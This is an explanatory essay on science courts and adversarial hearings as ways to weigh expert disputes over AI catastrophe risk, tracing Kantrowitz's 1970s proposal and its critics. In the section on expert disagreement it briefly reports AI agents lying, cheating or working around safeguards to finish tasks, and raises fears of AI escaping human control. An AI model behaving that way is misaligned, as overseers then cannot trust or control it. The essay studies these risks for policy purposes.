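# Science courts and other adversarial procedures for disputes over AI danger

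## Why experts' disputes over AI danger are hard to hear fairly

In an adversarial procedure, each side of a dispute builds its own case and attacks the other's under fixed rules. English and American courts try crimes this way. Governments seldom handle technical questions like this. They usually appoint a single expert panel that deliberates internally and issues one report. But people have occasionally proposed or held adversarial hearings on technical questions, such as the strength of Soviet nuclear forces or the safety of a power line.

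The dispute over the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer one of the same kind. The fear is that AI systems will kill a large part of humanity or permanently escape human control. Some AI researchers consider this likely and others consider it close to impossible. Legislators who can't check either side's reasoning have to decide what to allow.

### How far apart the experts are

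People in the field often state their view as a "p(doom)", which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The clearest evidence of how these guesses vary among researchers is still a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. Kauk (2026) reanalyzed their answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

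Loose definitions account for some of the disagreement in public debate. Axios points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include outcomes short of it. But the 1,321 researchers all answered the same question. AI Impacts also tried four versions of the question, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% on three of them and 10% on the fourth.

More recent surveys reveal less about how widely experts' estimates vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a standing panel of AI experts and forecasters, who answered in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. In another survey, reported in November by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over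 self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. However, people with quite different estimates of the risk can favour the same policy.

Well-known individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from eleven of them, including the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at below 0.01%.

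### What they disagree about

The differing estimates reflect disagreements about how the world works, including how fast AI will progress. AI companies are trying to automate their own research. Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers about this for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, which describes a loop that some of them expect, in which a system good enough at AI development designs a more capable successor, which is then better at designing the next. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that warns of a real risk that progress accelerates beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Many other researchers reject the idea of such explosive acceleration. The median risk estimate for the institute's rapid scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks,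 is five times that for its slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant. For a panellist whose own estimate changes that much between scenarios, the speed of progress is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change their view on the larger dispute.

Experts also disagree about whether AI can be controlled. Field's earlier survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that they fall into two camps. As *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the finding, one camp regards AI as a controllable tool and gives low probabilities of doom, while the other regards it as an uncontrollable agent and gives high ones. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The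 blog Planned Obsolescence points to thousands of public examples of AI agents that lied, cheated or worked around safeguards to finish a task. Two experts can accept all of these examples and still disagree about whether the same behaviour in a far more capable system would be a nuisance or a disaster.

The experts also disagree about whether smaller AI disasters would serve as warnings. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. In their written reasons, some panellists expected such events to bring in protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, and others did not. That question is as much about governments as about software, so a degree in computer science doesn't obviously qualify anyone to answer it.

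### Why the choice of panel matters

An official who cannot judge these questions has to choose someone else to judge them. Of the eleven people in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the five most worried would form a panel with a median estimate above 80%, and the five least worried would form one with a median between 10% and 20%. Both panels could include famous names, and each panel's estimate might well reflect only how its members were chosen.

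Something similar happens with larger groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% bracket, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The comparison is rough because the wording and answer format differed and AI had advanced in the meantime. But people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably not a representative sample of any wider group, and neither are people who choose to make a career of it.

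Strict qualifications for panel members don't remove the problem. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because the unconcerned haven't met the arguments, in which case a panel should consist of people who know the safety literature, or because worried people are more likely to read that literature. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by two computer scientists, leans towards the second explanation, arguing that belief in AI's power draws people into AI research and that a high p(doom) has become a badge of commitment among safety researchers. The correlation fits both explanations. Requiring knowledge of AI safety will probably produce a more worried panel than requiring only a record in machine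 learning, and both requirements sound reasonable.

The same essay uses a thought experiment to argue that the official cannot simply trust whoever has predicted best so far. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. The first is the better forecaster, yet to have a 95% chance of seeing the difference in their scores, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. The argument is strongest for very low probabilities. It is weaker when one side says 5% and the other says 50%, where the two sides may also expect different things to happen in the next few years. Planned Obsolescence includes watching whose predictions come true among the ordinary ways scientists reach agreement.

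Whoever frames the question also influences the answer. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team's answer to the title question was no. That needn't contradict the 2023 survey, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something nearer. Some critics also dislike the whole subject. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays their complaint that speculation about the far future distracts from present-day discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to workers.

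Suppose the official does appoint a balanced panel of nine. Five members put the risk at 1% and four at 40%, and they agree to write that the risk is "uncertain but serious enough to deserve attention". All nine can sign that sentence honestly, but readers can't tell from it how the panel split. Summaries of surveys have the same defect. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) opens with the statement that AI is a severe threat to national security, finance and information technology, according to a study of 272 experts. A minister who stops there will not know whether 270 of them thought so or 150. Kauk found an extreme case when he put the 2023 question to 241 language models. The middle 90% answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, and he warns that the models may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

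A panel can publish its dissents, and sometimes its members agree because they have persuaded one another. Slow agreement can also have value. The blog Planned Obsolescence defends the cautious habits of science, arguing that they work, as courts do, among people with biases and conflicts of interest. Its concern is that they may take too long. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report 94 years later.

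### One dispute, heard three ways

Suppose, for example, that an official wants to know whether the AI tools of late 2025 speed programmers up. Earlier in 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. According to Planned Obsolescence, the experiment broke down when METR's researchers tried it with the newer tools, because programmers didn't want to do their normal tasks without AI and so dropped out or changed what they worked on.

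In a deliberative procedure, the members of one body, usually a group of experts, reason together towards a shared answer. The international scientific panels on AI broadly work this way. The official might appoint five specialists, who read the studies, argue in private and report that recent tools probably save time on some tasks, though the evidence is limited. The specialists can correct one another without losing face, but if one of them thought the dropouts proved nothing, the official may never find out.

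In an inquisitorial procedure, the decider, or an investigator working for the decider, gathers and examines the evidence. Here the investigator asks METR for its raw data, calls the programmers who left, and times some of them as they repeat old tasks. This can turn up facts that neither side would have volunteered. But the outcome depends heavily on one person's idea of which questions to ask, and if the investigator settles on a theory early, there is no opponent to challenge it.

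In an adversarial procedure, the official finds one team that believes in the speed-up and one that doubts it. The believers submit a factual statement: experienced programmers finish their work faster with the tools of late 2025. The doubters challenge it, which makes it a contested statement, and argue that a programmer's reluctance to give up a tool shows only that the programmer likes it. The believers reply that the people who gained most were the most likely to leave the study, so the remaining data understate the benefit. A referee, a neutral person who enforces the rules without deciding the facts, keeps both teams to the point. A judge may then rule, or the official may just read the exchange. Each team has good reason to look for flaws in the other's case, but little reason to mention a fact that weakens both cases. The team with the better debater also has an unearned advantage,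 and the procedure leaves out anyone who thinks the question itself is misguided.

### Three goals that can come apart

People who recommend one of these procedures often have different benefits in mind. One is that the hearing should reach correct answers more often than other methods do. To test that, researchers need cases whose answers are already known or soon will be. Nobody has such a case for human extinction, so the evidence has to come from other questions.

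Both sides should see the same evidence, have a comparable chance to speak, and be able to answer the strongest charge against them. A hearing that is fair in this way can still reach a false conclusion, just as an investigator who shuts one side out can happen to be right. Fairness matters more when somebody stands to lose a lot from the decision. In AI as Normal Technology's example, a government that restricts the open release of AI models imposes a loss on the people who would have used them, and owes them more of an explanation than a probability.

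The non-expert decider also needs something usable. In the programming dispute, a bare "yes" would be easy for the official to use but hard to trust, and three hundred pages of expert argument would be more trustworthy but too unwieldy to use easily. The official would benefit more from learning which statements both teams accept, which they still contest, and what evidence would change their minds. A procedure might provide this without settling who is right.

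### Four forms of adversarial procedure

Attempts to apply the idea to technical disputes have produced four main forms. In a science court, a public hearing proposed by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, expert advocates dispute factual statements before scientist judges, who publish findings on the facts and leave policy to others. In competitive analysis, an intelligence practice, a second team gets the same data as the first and argues for its own reading, and the officials in charge compare the two sets of conclusions. In red-team and blue-team review, a red team attacks a claim or report and a blue team defends it, often without a judge, producing a record of criticisms and replies. (Red-teaming an AI model is a different practice, in which people probe the model for failures.) In adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on questions or tests that could show who is right,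 accept the results in place of a judge, and publish them together. Some forecasting studies have brought together people worried about AI and sceptics in a similar way.

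## The science court, step by step

Of the four forms, the science court looks most like a trial. Kantrowitz, who ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, first described it in 1967 in a two-page article in the journal Science. He called it the "Institution for Scientific Judgment", and a journalist gave it the name "science court" nine years later.

Kantrowitz was concerned with mixed questions, meaning policy questions that depend on both facts and values. For example, whether to ban an artificial sweetener depends partly on how many cancers it causes, which scientists can study. It also depends on how many cancers a country should accept in return for sugar-free sweet food, which scientists have no special standing to decide. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, explains that Kantrowitz had in mind cases at the edge of research, where a government must act before scientists agree.

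Governments already got advice in such cases from scientific advisory committees, but Kantrowitz distrusted them because their members often arrived with their minds made up and seldom had to account for themselves in public. A member who dislikes nuclear power on political grounds can let that shape a technical judgement about reactor safety, and a reader of the committee's report may have no way to notice. Kantrowitz later complained about Washington insiders whose advice mixed science with moral and political motives.

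He proposed three rules. The first is to separate the factual part of a mixed question from its moral and political part, and to judge only the factual part. The second is to separate the judge from the advocate, because somebody who has to argue for one answer can't also weigh all the answers objectively. The third is to publish the result, which lets other people reuse the findings and reasoning in later disputes and criticize the judges if they reason badly.

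The science court differs most from a committee in separating judges from advocates. A committee needs members who know the subject well and can still judge it impartially, and Kantrowitz doubted that governments were finding such people. His rule requires only the judges to be neutral, so the advocates can be as partisan as they like.

The article made little impression at first. Cavicchi's bibliography, *The Science Court* (1993), lists only four works on the subject from before 1975, but more than a dozen from 1976 alone. Meanwhile, the sociologist Allan Mazur arrived at nearly the same idea. In his memoir, *The Science Court* (1993), Mazur recalls comparing the disputes over nuclear power and over fluoride in drinking water, and noticing that the experts in both talked past each other. In 1973 he proposed that opposing experts confront each other before scientists who would rule on purely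 technical matters, such as how many cancers a given amount of radiation might cause in a population. These judges might decide that one side was wrong, or that the evidence couldn't settle the point. Kantrowitz incorporated Mazur's work into his own proposal.

In 1975 Kantrowitz restated his three rules in the magazine American Scientist and added cross-examination, which advocates would use to expose weaknesses in the other side's case. He also proposed choosing the judges from a group of distinguished people who devoted themselves to scientific judgement. Jurs argues that these additions turned a temporary advisory panel into a true and permanent court. The changes also made the proposal easier to attack, since a permanent bench of eminent judges is more alarming than a panel that disbands.

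The timing was good. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk explains in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022) that scientists in the 1970s still had direct influence over politics and the prestige they had won in the Second World War. But they disagreed with one another, which confused the public. Mazur remembers newspaper advertisements in which hundreds of scientists opposed nuclear power one day and hundreds supported it another.

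### How a case would run

Early in 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force to work out the details. Kantrowitz chaired it and Mazur was a member. The two of them wrote most of its interim report, which appeared in Science that August. Kantrowitz had persuaded the editor to print it as an article without peer review. The report proposed an experimental series of trial cases on important policy issues and set out a procedure for them.

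The first step is to choose an issue, which should be a decision the government currently faces that depends on disputed facts. Physics Today's *Advisory group recommends test of science court* (1976) mentions nuclear reactor safety, the use of pesticides and the effect of fluorocarbons on the ozone layer as possible subjects. Kantrowitz told the magazine that the first case needed two sides that both wanted to be heard and to cross-examine their opponents. Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*, uses the sweetener saccharin as an example. The court would ask whether saccharin causes cancer in humans, and if so, to what degree and under what circumstances.

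The inquiry then needs funding. In the version that Physics Today described in May, the government body that had to make the decision would sponsor the inquiry and pay for it. The interim report instead suggested funding the first case with a grant from the National Science Foundation. If public money covers both sides' costs, a consumer group can face an industry on more equal terms.

The court would next select the case managers, who each lead one side and submit its factual statements. It would invite interested groups to propose a case and then choose among the proposals, much as a government agency chooses a contractor. In a dispute over saccharin, a consumer group and an association of soft-drink makers might apply. The choice matters because a weak case manager could lose even with strong evidence.

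*The Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks, 1980) describes the judges as a panel of impartial and competent scientists from disciplines adjacent to the dispute and not involved in it. For saccharin, they might be a statistician, a biochemist and a kidney specialist, none of whom has worked on sweeteners. In May the plan was for the two sides' advocates to put the panel together. By August, according to Jurs, the task force wanted scientific agencies to collaborate in choosing it.

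In many ordinary trials, one judge both enforces the rules and decides the facts. In the science court, a referee enforces the rules and a panel of scientists decides the facts, so the scientists don't need to know how to run a hearing and the referee doesn't need to know the science in dispute.

Once these people are in place, each case manager submits a list of factual statements. The manager who thinks saccharin is dangerous might start with "rats fed large amounts of saccharin develop more bladder tumours than other rats" and go on to "people who use saccharin every day have a higher risk of bladder cancer". The judges check that the statements contain no value preferences, so "saccharin poses an unacceptable risk" could not stay on the list.

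Each manager then decides which statements on the other's list to challenge. The opposing manager might accept the statement about rats and challenge the one about people. Judges and advocates study the lists together to narrow the debate to the essential disagreements. Mazur thinks the list of agreed facts was the task force's most important addition to the earlier designs, because it gives policymakers something useful before anyone argues in front of a judge.

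The contested statements go to a public hearing, where each side presents its evidence and questions the other's experts. The defender of saccharin might ask how much more saccharin the rats ate, relative to their weight, than a person who drinks diet soda, and why a human bladder should react as a rat's does. The opponent might ask whether the studies of human users were large enough to detect a small increase in risk. Martin, a law professor, considers cross-examination especially suited to finding the truth. He complains of reading two scholarly discussions of an issue that reach opposite conclusions and never answer each other's arguments. Experts can't avoid the other side's arguments as easily when they are being questioned.

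In May the task force was still debating how much of the procedure should be oral. Kantrowitz told Physics Today that written argument would leave little room for dramatic clashes, and that the issues were dramatic enough without them. He expected to vary the mix of oral and written testimony from one trial case to the next to see what worked.

### What the judges would publish

At the end the court publishes three kinds of result:

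- statements that one side made and the other didn't challenge
- contested statements, each with the judges' finding
- points on which the judges can make no finding, because the existing evidence gives them no basis for one

In the saccharin case, the statement about rats would go on the list of unchallenged statements. The judges might find that the human studies rule out a large increase in bladder cancer, but that nobody can yet say whether there is a small one. They could also suggest research to help answer that question. A divided committee might have reported only that the safety of saccharin was uncertain. An official reading the court's report would learn that the uncertainty concerned a small risk to people, and that both sides accepted the animal evidence.

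The court makes no policy recommendations, so it wouldn't advise anyone to ban saccharin, restrict it or leave it on sale. The Scientist's *Contemplating a Science Court* gives a larger example, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield in space against ballistic missiles. A science court might judge whether such a shield was technically feasible and how its costs compared with those of the alternatives, but not whether the United States should deploy one.

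Martin defends this restriction by arguing that scientists are no better or worse than other people at deciding which risks are acceptable, so their expertise shouldn't give their opinions on that subject extra weight. By the same reasoning, he argues that if there is too little information to say how likely a nuclear accident is, whether to build the reactor anyway is a policy question. An official who treats "no finding" as "no danger" has therefore made a policy decision, perhaps without realising it.

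### The meeting at Leesburg and the loss of support

The task force presented its plan for discussion in September 1976 at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia. About 250 scientists, engineers, lawyers, administrators and reporters attended. By then the proposal had an image problem. According to Mazur, the journalist Daniel Greenberg had coined "science court" in a snide article that February, the New York Times had run a cartoon of laboratory instruments in judges' robes, and critics were writing about a "supreme court" of science.

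The best known of these critics was the anthropologist Margaret Mead. Mazur watched her and Kantrowitz try to charm each other into changing their minds, and reports that Kantrowitz won. Mead ended up endorsing the trial, but not necessarily a permanent court, since she could doubt that the court would work and still want to see it tested.

Jurs found that accounts of the meeting's mood differ. Kantrowitz thought the participants had generally endorsed the proposal, with notable exceptions. A reporter for BioScience also thought the opponents were clearly in the minority, but Nature's reporter thought nobody had really decided anything. The proposal still gained support over the following months. In January 1977 the New York Times reported that 28 leaders had endorsed a test. Mazur describes them as the leaders of the country's major scientific societies, and Jurs lists the American Physical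 Society and the American Chemical Society among the organisations. Ford and Jimmy Carter, his opponent in the 1976 presidential election, had both endorsed the general principle, and money from the National Science Foundation seemed to be on its way.

Carter took office that same month, and the plan for a federal test faded without public explanation. Mazur remembers the new White House as having other priorities but not being hostile. Kantrowitz was more bitter. In *Elitism vs. Checks and Balances in Communicating Scientific Information to the Public* (1993), quoted by Jurs, he accuses both sides of Washington's "politics-science complex" of paying lip service to new procedures while refusing to help create an institution that might be hard to control. Both men had drafted the proposal, and both explanations could be true, since an administration with no strong objection to an idea may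 still not spend effort on a body whose findings could embarrass it. The governor of Minnesota tried to arrange a science court for a dispute over a power line, but the two sides never agreed on one. By 1980 the proposal was no longer under serious consideration.

Martin offered a third possible explanation. He suspected that the court was too grandiose and suited only to a small class of problems of great national significance. A full hearing would be wasteful for a decision about a few thousand dollars in a budget. He suggested that existing agencies instead adopt a scaled-down version of the procedure to fit their circumstances, and he understood that Kantrowitz had recently moved in the same direction. Agencies could then keep the exchange of statements and the cross-examination without waiting for anyone to found a court.

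### Would a verdict have too much authority?

Some critics thought that nobody could separate the facts from the values, and others that adversarial argument rewards winning more than truth. Two objections were about the judges, one being that people would believe them too readily.

Before the Leesburg meeting, the biologist Barry Commoner had called the proposal "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science". At Leesburg, critics asked whether a little-known scientist could ever challenge such a court's findings. There were also worries that funders might stop supporting researchers whose view had lost. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin argued that readers might take the findings as definitive and overlook the qualifications the judges had attached to them.

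According to Physics Today, Kantrowitz replied that the court would be more than another panel that detractors could dismiss as biased towards the establishment. He expected the public to widely accept its results because advocates of all sides would contest each other's claims under due process and the judges would stay away from values. This is a good reason to trust the court more than a committee, but it does little to reassure people who feared that the public would trust the court too much, since they would have more to worry about if Kantrowitz was right about public acceptance.

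Martin answers the fear more directly. *The Proposed "Science Court"* (Martin, 1977) holds that any conclusion the court reached would be valid only until new evidence arose. His 1979 article explains why officials need a conclusion. Scientists can wait forever for the correct answer, and even Newton's highly successful physics turned out to be only a close approximation. An official who has to rule on a food additive can't wait, because delay may lead to deaths if the additive is harmful and cost money if it isn't. So the court would give an answer that was "final" for that dispute, and scientists could keep looking for the correct one.

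That answers the objection that the court would close scientific questions for good, but it doesn't address Nelkin's worry about careless readers. A newspaper could still print "science court clears saccharin" above a much narrower finding. Martin wanted any such procedure to state its uncertainty and quantify it where possible, which would help readers who get past the headline. Newspapers can misreport an advisory committee's findings in the same way, and the committee's report usually includes less of the opposing argument for anyone to check.

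A more drastic remedy is to drop the verdict. Martin describes a "conflict-clarifying conference", proposed by the Washington attorney Don Scroggin, in which a referee helps the parties write a joint paper. The paper states what they agree on, and each party explains in the same language why they can't agree on the rest. Mazur, after some small trials of his own, also came to think that the court could work without judges. Without a ruling, an official has to decide alone what to make of the remaining disagreements.

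### Can a competent judge be neutral?

The other objection was that suitable judges don't exist. Nelkin doubted that anyone could select judges without predispositions. Richard Talbott, another critic, saw a contradiction in the selection rules, because people who understand a technical dispute well enough to judge it have probably already formed firm views that disqualify them.

Kantrowitz's solution was to choose judges from adjacent fields. They would know how to read data and spot a bad inference, but would have less reason to have taken a side. Martin claimed only that the selection problem had an answer plausible enough to make a test worthwhile. Judges from outside the field also depend more on what the advocates choose to tell them, because they know less about the subject beforehand. Kantrowitz's standing group of judges would gain experience over several cases, but each side could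 use their past rulings to guess how they would vote.

The rule would be harder to apply to AI than to saccharin. Statisticians and computer-security specialists could follow much of the technical argument, but many of them use AI every day and have opinions about where it is heading. Excluding safety researchers would probably also tilt the panel towards people who are less worried, since Field found that people more familiar with AI safety tend to be more concerned. The task force's earlier plan, in which the opposing advocates chose the panel themselves, might work better here because each side could refuse a judge it considered hostile. But the advocates might fail to agree on any judges, in which case the hearing could not take place.

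## Turning a policy dispute into questions of fact

Before a science court can hear a case, somebody has to turn a policy question, such as whether to build a power line, into factual statements that experts can argue about. Kantrowitz's design depends on this step, but several of his critics thought nobody could do it without reintroducing politics.

### Questions that science can state but not answer

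Some questions look factual, but no affordable experiment will settle them. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called them "trans-scientific", meaning questions of fact that can be stated in the language of science but that science can't answer.

In one of his examples, experiments at high doses had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of mutations in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, roughly the yearly dose that regulators of the time accepted for groups of the public, would raise the rate by half a per cent. To check this directly with 95% confidence, researchers would need about eight billion mice. Even for 60% confidence, they would need 195 million.

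Weinberg also distrusted estimates of the chance of very unlikely events, such as a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers can list the ways in which components might fail and combine the failure rates, and they might arrive at one in ten million per reactor per year. But nobody can prove that the list is complete, or check the total by running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Weinberg also doubted that social scientists would ever reliably predict what one person will do, or how a unique event involving many people will turn out. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to estimate what Khrushchev would do, and knowing how leaders behave on average would not have helped him much.

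A letter in reply, published in the same journal and also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, complained that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it can't answer yet. The difference matters to an official because paying for research, and perhaps putting off the decision, makes sense only if science can eventually answer the question.

Weinberg thought adversarial hearings suited trans-scientific questions, which science can't answer, and not ordinary scientific ones. If science can answer a question, he argued, scientists should answer it by doing experiments and criticizing each other's work. Cross-examination by lawyers is good at exposing a dishonest witness but poor at identifying a competent scientist. When the evidence can't settle a question, though, it becomes very important that scientists are honest about where the evidence runs out, and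 an opponent can force them to be. In a bitter dispute over low-level radiation, neither the scientists who raised the alarm nor most of the nuclear scientists who opposed them were quite willing to say that the question was unresolvable.

Kantrowitz would have put that dispute before his judges too, but they would have published "no finding" and stopped. Weinberg had in mind bodies such as the boards that license nuclear reactors, which have to decide on a licence even when the evidence is incomplete.

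### Who chooses the question?

The physicist Barry Casper objected to an earlier part of the process, the choice of significant questions. Jurs quotes him asking whether that choice is independent of political and value judgements, and answering, "In general it is not."

*Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, by Mazur, Marino and Becker, describes the 1970s campaigns against new high-voltage power lines in New York and Minnesota. Opponents feared that the electromagnetic fields around the lines would harm people's health. They also objected that the utility companies were forcing farmers to sell land, and that the lines would encourage the building of nuclear power plants. A court that asks only whether the fields are harmful addresses the objection that scientists can rule on. If the judges find no harm, the companies will seem to have won the whole argument, even though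 the court never considered the objections about land and nuclear power.

Sometimes the scientific question is irrelevant. In *Which Scientist Do You Believe* (1995), the law professor Thomas Field considers a homeowner whose house loses value because buyers fear a nearby power line. The owner has lost the money whether or not the fear is reasonable, so a claim for compensation shouldn't depend on what the line's electromagnetic fields do to human cells. Field also reports a proposal by the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette that people affected by a decision should have a say in framing the issues. The choice of questions would still be political, but an agency or company would no longer make it alone.

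According to Jurs, Casper also thought that separating the facts from moral and political considerations would be undesirable even if it were possible, because the issues become important only in combination with those considerations. The sociologist Dorothy Nelkin shared this objection, drawing on her research into technical controversies, in which scientific facts did not overcome a conflict of values and could even reinforce it. For example, a farmer who doesn't want a pylon in his field has little reason to drop his objection when he learns that the pylon won't make him ill.

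Kantrowitz was still answering this objection in 1994, at a conference that Field describes. He said that better separation was possible if people tried, but this does not refute Casper's point about the choice of questions. That point also applies to committees. Whoever writes a committee's terms of reference usually does so without an opponent present, whereas each side in the science court at least submits its own list of statements.

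### How much evidence is enough?

Suppose everyone agrees that the question is whether a certain chemical causes cancer in humans. The philosopher Cranor (1993) argues in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions* that values come in again when the judges decide how much evidence they need.

By convention, scientists call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large no more than 5% of the time. The convention protects them against false positives, or believing in an effect that doesn't exist. A public health agency may be more afraid of a false negative, such as leaving a cancer-causing chemical on sale. Cranor compares the 5% convention to the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt" and points out that other courts ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false. A researcher and an agency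 can therefore look at the same study, make no mistakes, and disagree about whether it shows the chemical is dangerous.

If the judges of a science court followed the habits of research, they would often report that there was not enough evidence. In a dispute over a chemical, such a report would help the manufacturer, even though it sounds neutral, because the law usually leaves a chemical on the market until somebody shows that it is harmful.

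The judges might try to avoid the problem by publishing a range of likely effects and letting officials decide how much proof to demand. Cranor acknowledges that there are more neutral ways to present statistics, but he expects that a report without any policy judgements would be almost unintelligible to all but a few experts. In a hard case, he thinks, the two sides might agree on little beyond the number of tumours in each group of animals. He would rather people debate whole packages, each combining the data, a standard of proof and a policy. His argument concerns toxic substances, and he leaves open how far it applies elsewhere. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* argues more generally that scientific reasoning requires value judgements even in its internal stages, but that science can still be objective.

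### Mazur's exchange over the power lines

Mazur thought the philosophical objection had confused matters. He argued that only the values that divide the two sides have to be removed from a statement of fact, because values that both sides share, or that are too subtle to affect a practical decision, do no harm.

Mazur was more worried about how claims were worded. The claim that apple juice is harmful is almost impossible to refute, because the other side would have to rule out every possible illness. One scientist who opposed supersonic aircraft wanted a science court to consider whether their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", which even a tiny reduction would confirm. Mazur did not think experts usually did this on purpose, since people under attack tend to state their position in a way that is hard to refute.

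Mazur acted as a referee himself to find out whether one could get past such defences. He wrote to Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, two scientists at a Syracuse hospital who had warned that the fields from high-voltage lines might be dangerous, and to four experts associated with the opposite view. The two sides had been involved in the controversy from 1974 to 1977 with almost no direct contact.

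Becker and Marino sent him three claims: that fields of this type can cause biological effects in people, that the fields from high-voltage lines are likely to do so, and that nobody can show such an effect to be harmless. Most of the other experts replied that the claims were vague and untestable. They objected that "biological effects" covered too much and "likely" had no clear meaning, and that to refute the first claim they would have to prove that no effect exists.

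The letters also exposed a misunderstanding. Becker and Marino had begun with the possibility of biological effects because they believed one of their opponents considered such effects impossible. When Mazur asked him, he denied holding that view.

Becker and Marino then rewrote their list. They now claimed that people who spend as little as five years in the field of a 765-kilovolt line of a specified design will be more likely to differ from similar people elsewhere in growth, stress levels, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. For each, they named measurements such as height, blood pressure and reaction time. An opponent could now refute these claims by comparing the two groups and finding no difference beyond chance.

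Three of the four experts commented on the new list. Two found it specific enough to say that they disagreed with it. The third still considered it "almost impossible to judge". He wrote that Becker and Marino should state the field strength and length of exposure more precisely and name every measurement in advance. Otherwise they could always propose another measurement when the first ones came out normal. Mazur stopped the exchange there, and the experts who defended the lines declined to go on to a hearing.

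### What the exchange can support

By 1993 Mazur was drawing strong conclusions from this exchange and from a few hearings Kantrowitz had held at universities. He wrote that isolating the scientific questions was easy in practice. When opposing experts met, they discovered that they disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had thought. The few claims still in dispute at the end were always ones nobody could settle at the time, usually because the data didn't exist.

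The earlier account he wrote with Marino and Becker is more restrained. One disagreement disappeared when an expert denied holding a view attributed to them, and some vague claims became much easier to test. But two experts still rejected the revised claims, and a third doubted that anyone could test them. The account doesn't record either side changing its mind about whether the lines were dangerous.

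The trial was also tiny, with six experts and one round of revision. The referee had helped design the science court, and two of the experts later helped him write about it. The trial is decent evidence that a referee can get hostile experts to turn vague warnings into checkable claims, but it doesn't show how often this would work or whether factual disagreements usually shrink when people write them down. Because Mazur limited the exchange to biological effects, it also didn't answer Casper's objection.

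Mazur wanted to drop the judges because of this pattern. If there is never enough data to settle the claims still in dispute, he reasoned, the judges will keep reporting that nobody can settle them, and a government can learn that without appointing a panel. A referee could instead help the two sides write down where they agree and disagree, much as in Scroggin's conflict-clarifying conference.

The argument works only if opponents concede every point that the evidence settles, and they may not. A side might keep contesting a well-supported statement out of stubbornness, or because conceding it would be politically damaging, and an official would then see it on the same list as questions that really are open. In the power-line exchange, two experts thought that the revised claims were false. An official would have wanted to know whether they had good grounds, and a list of disagreements would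 have done little to show that. Removing the judges does partly answer Cranor's objection, because officials, rather than a panel of scientists, then decide how much evidence is enough, and officials can at least be held accountable for that decision.

### An illustration: AI and biological weapons

One example of how the sorting might work in an AI dispute is the question of whether AI models help novices (people with little or no laboratory training) make biological weapons. AI models do well on written biology tests, but a person can know the theory and still fail at the laboratory work.

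*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test, in a real laboratory, of whether AI helps novices do biology work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups, which spent up to eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Five of the 76 people without AI completed the core tasks, as did four of the 77 with AI.

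Suppose a referee collects six statements from a worried team and a sceptical team. The teams and their statements are imaginary, and the table shows one plausible way to sort the statements.

| Statement | Category |
|---|---|
| In the 2025 trial, people with AI completed the core tasks no more often than people without it. | Agreed |
| The AI models of mid-2025 gave novices no real help with this kind of work. | Contested |
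| The best models of late 2026 help novices more than those of mid-2025 did. | Contested, but a new trial could answer it |
| By 2035, a novice will use AI to make a biological weapon that kills more than a thousand people. | Unanswerable |
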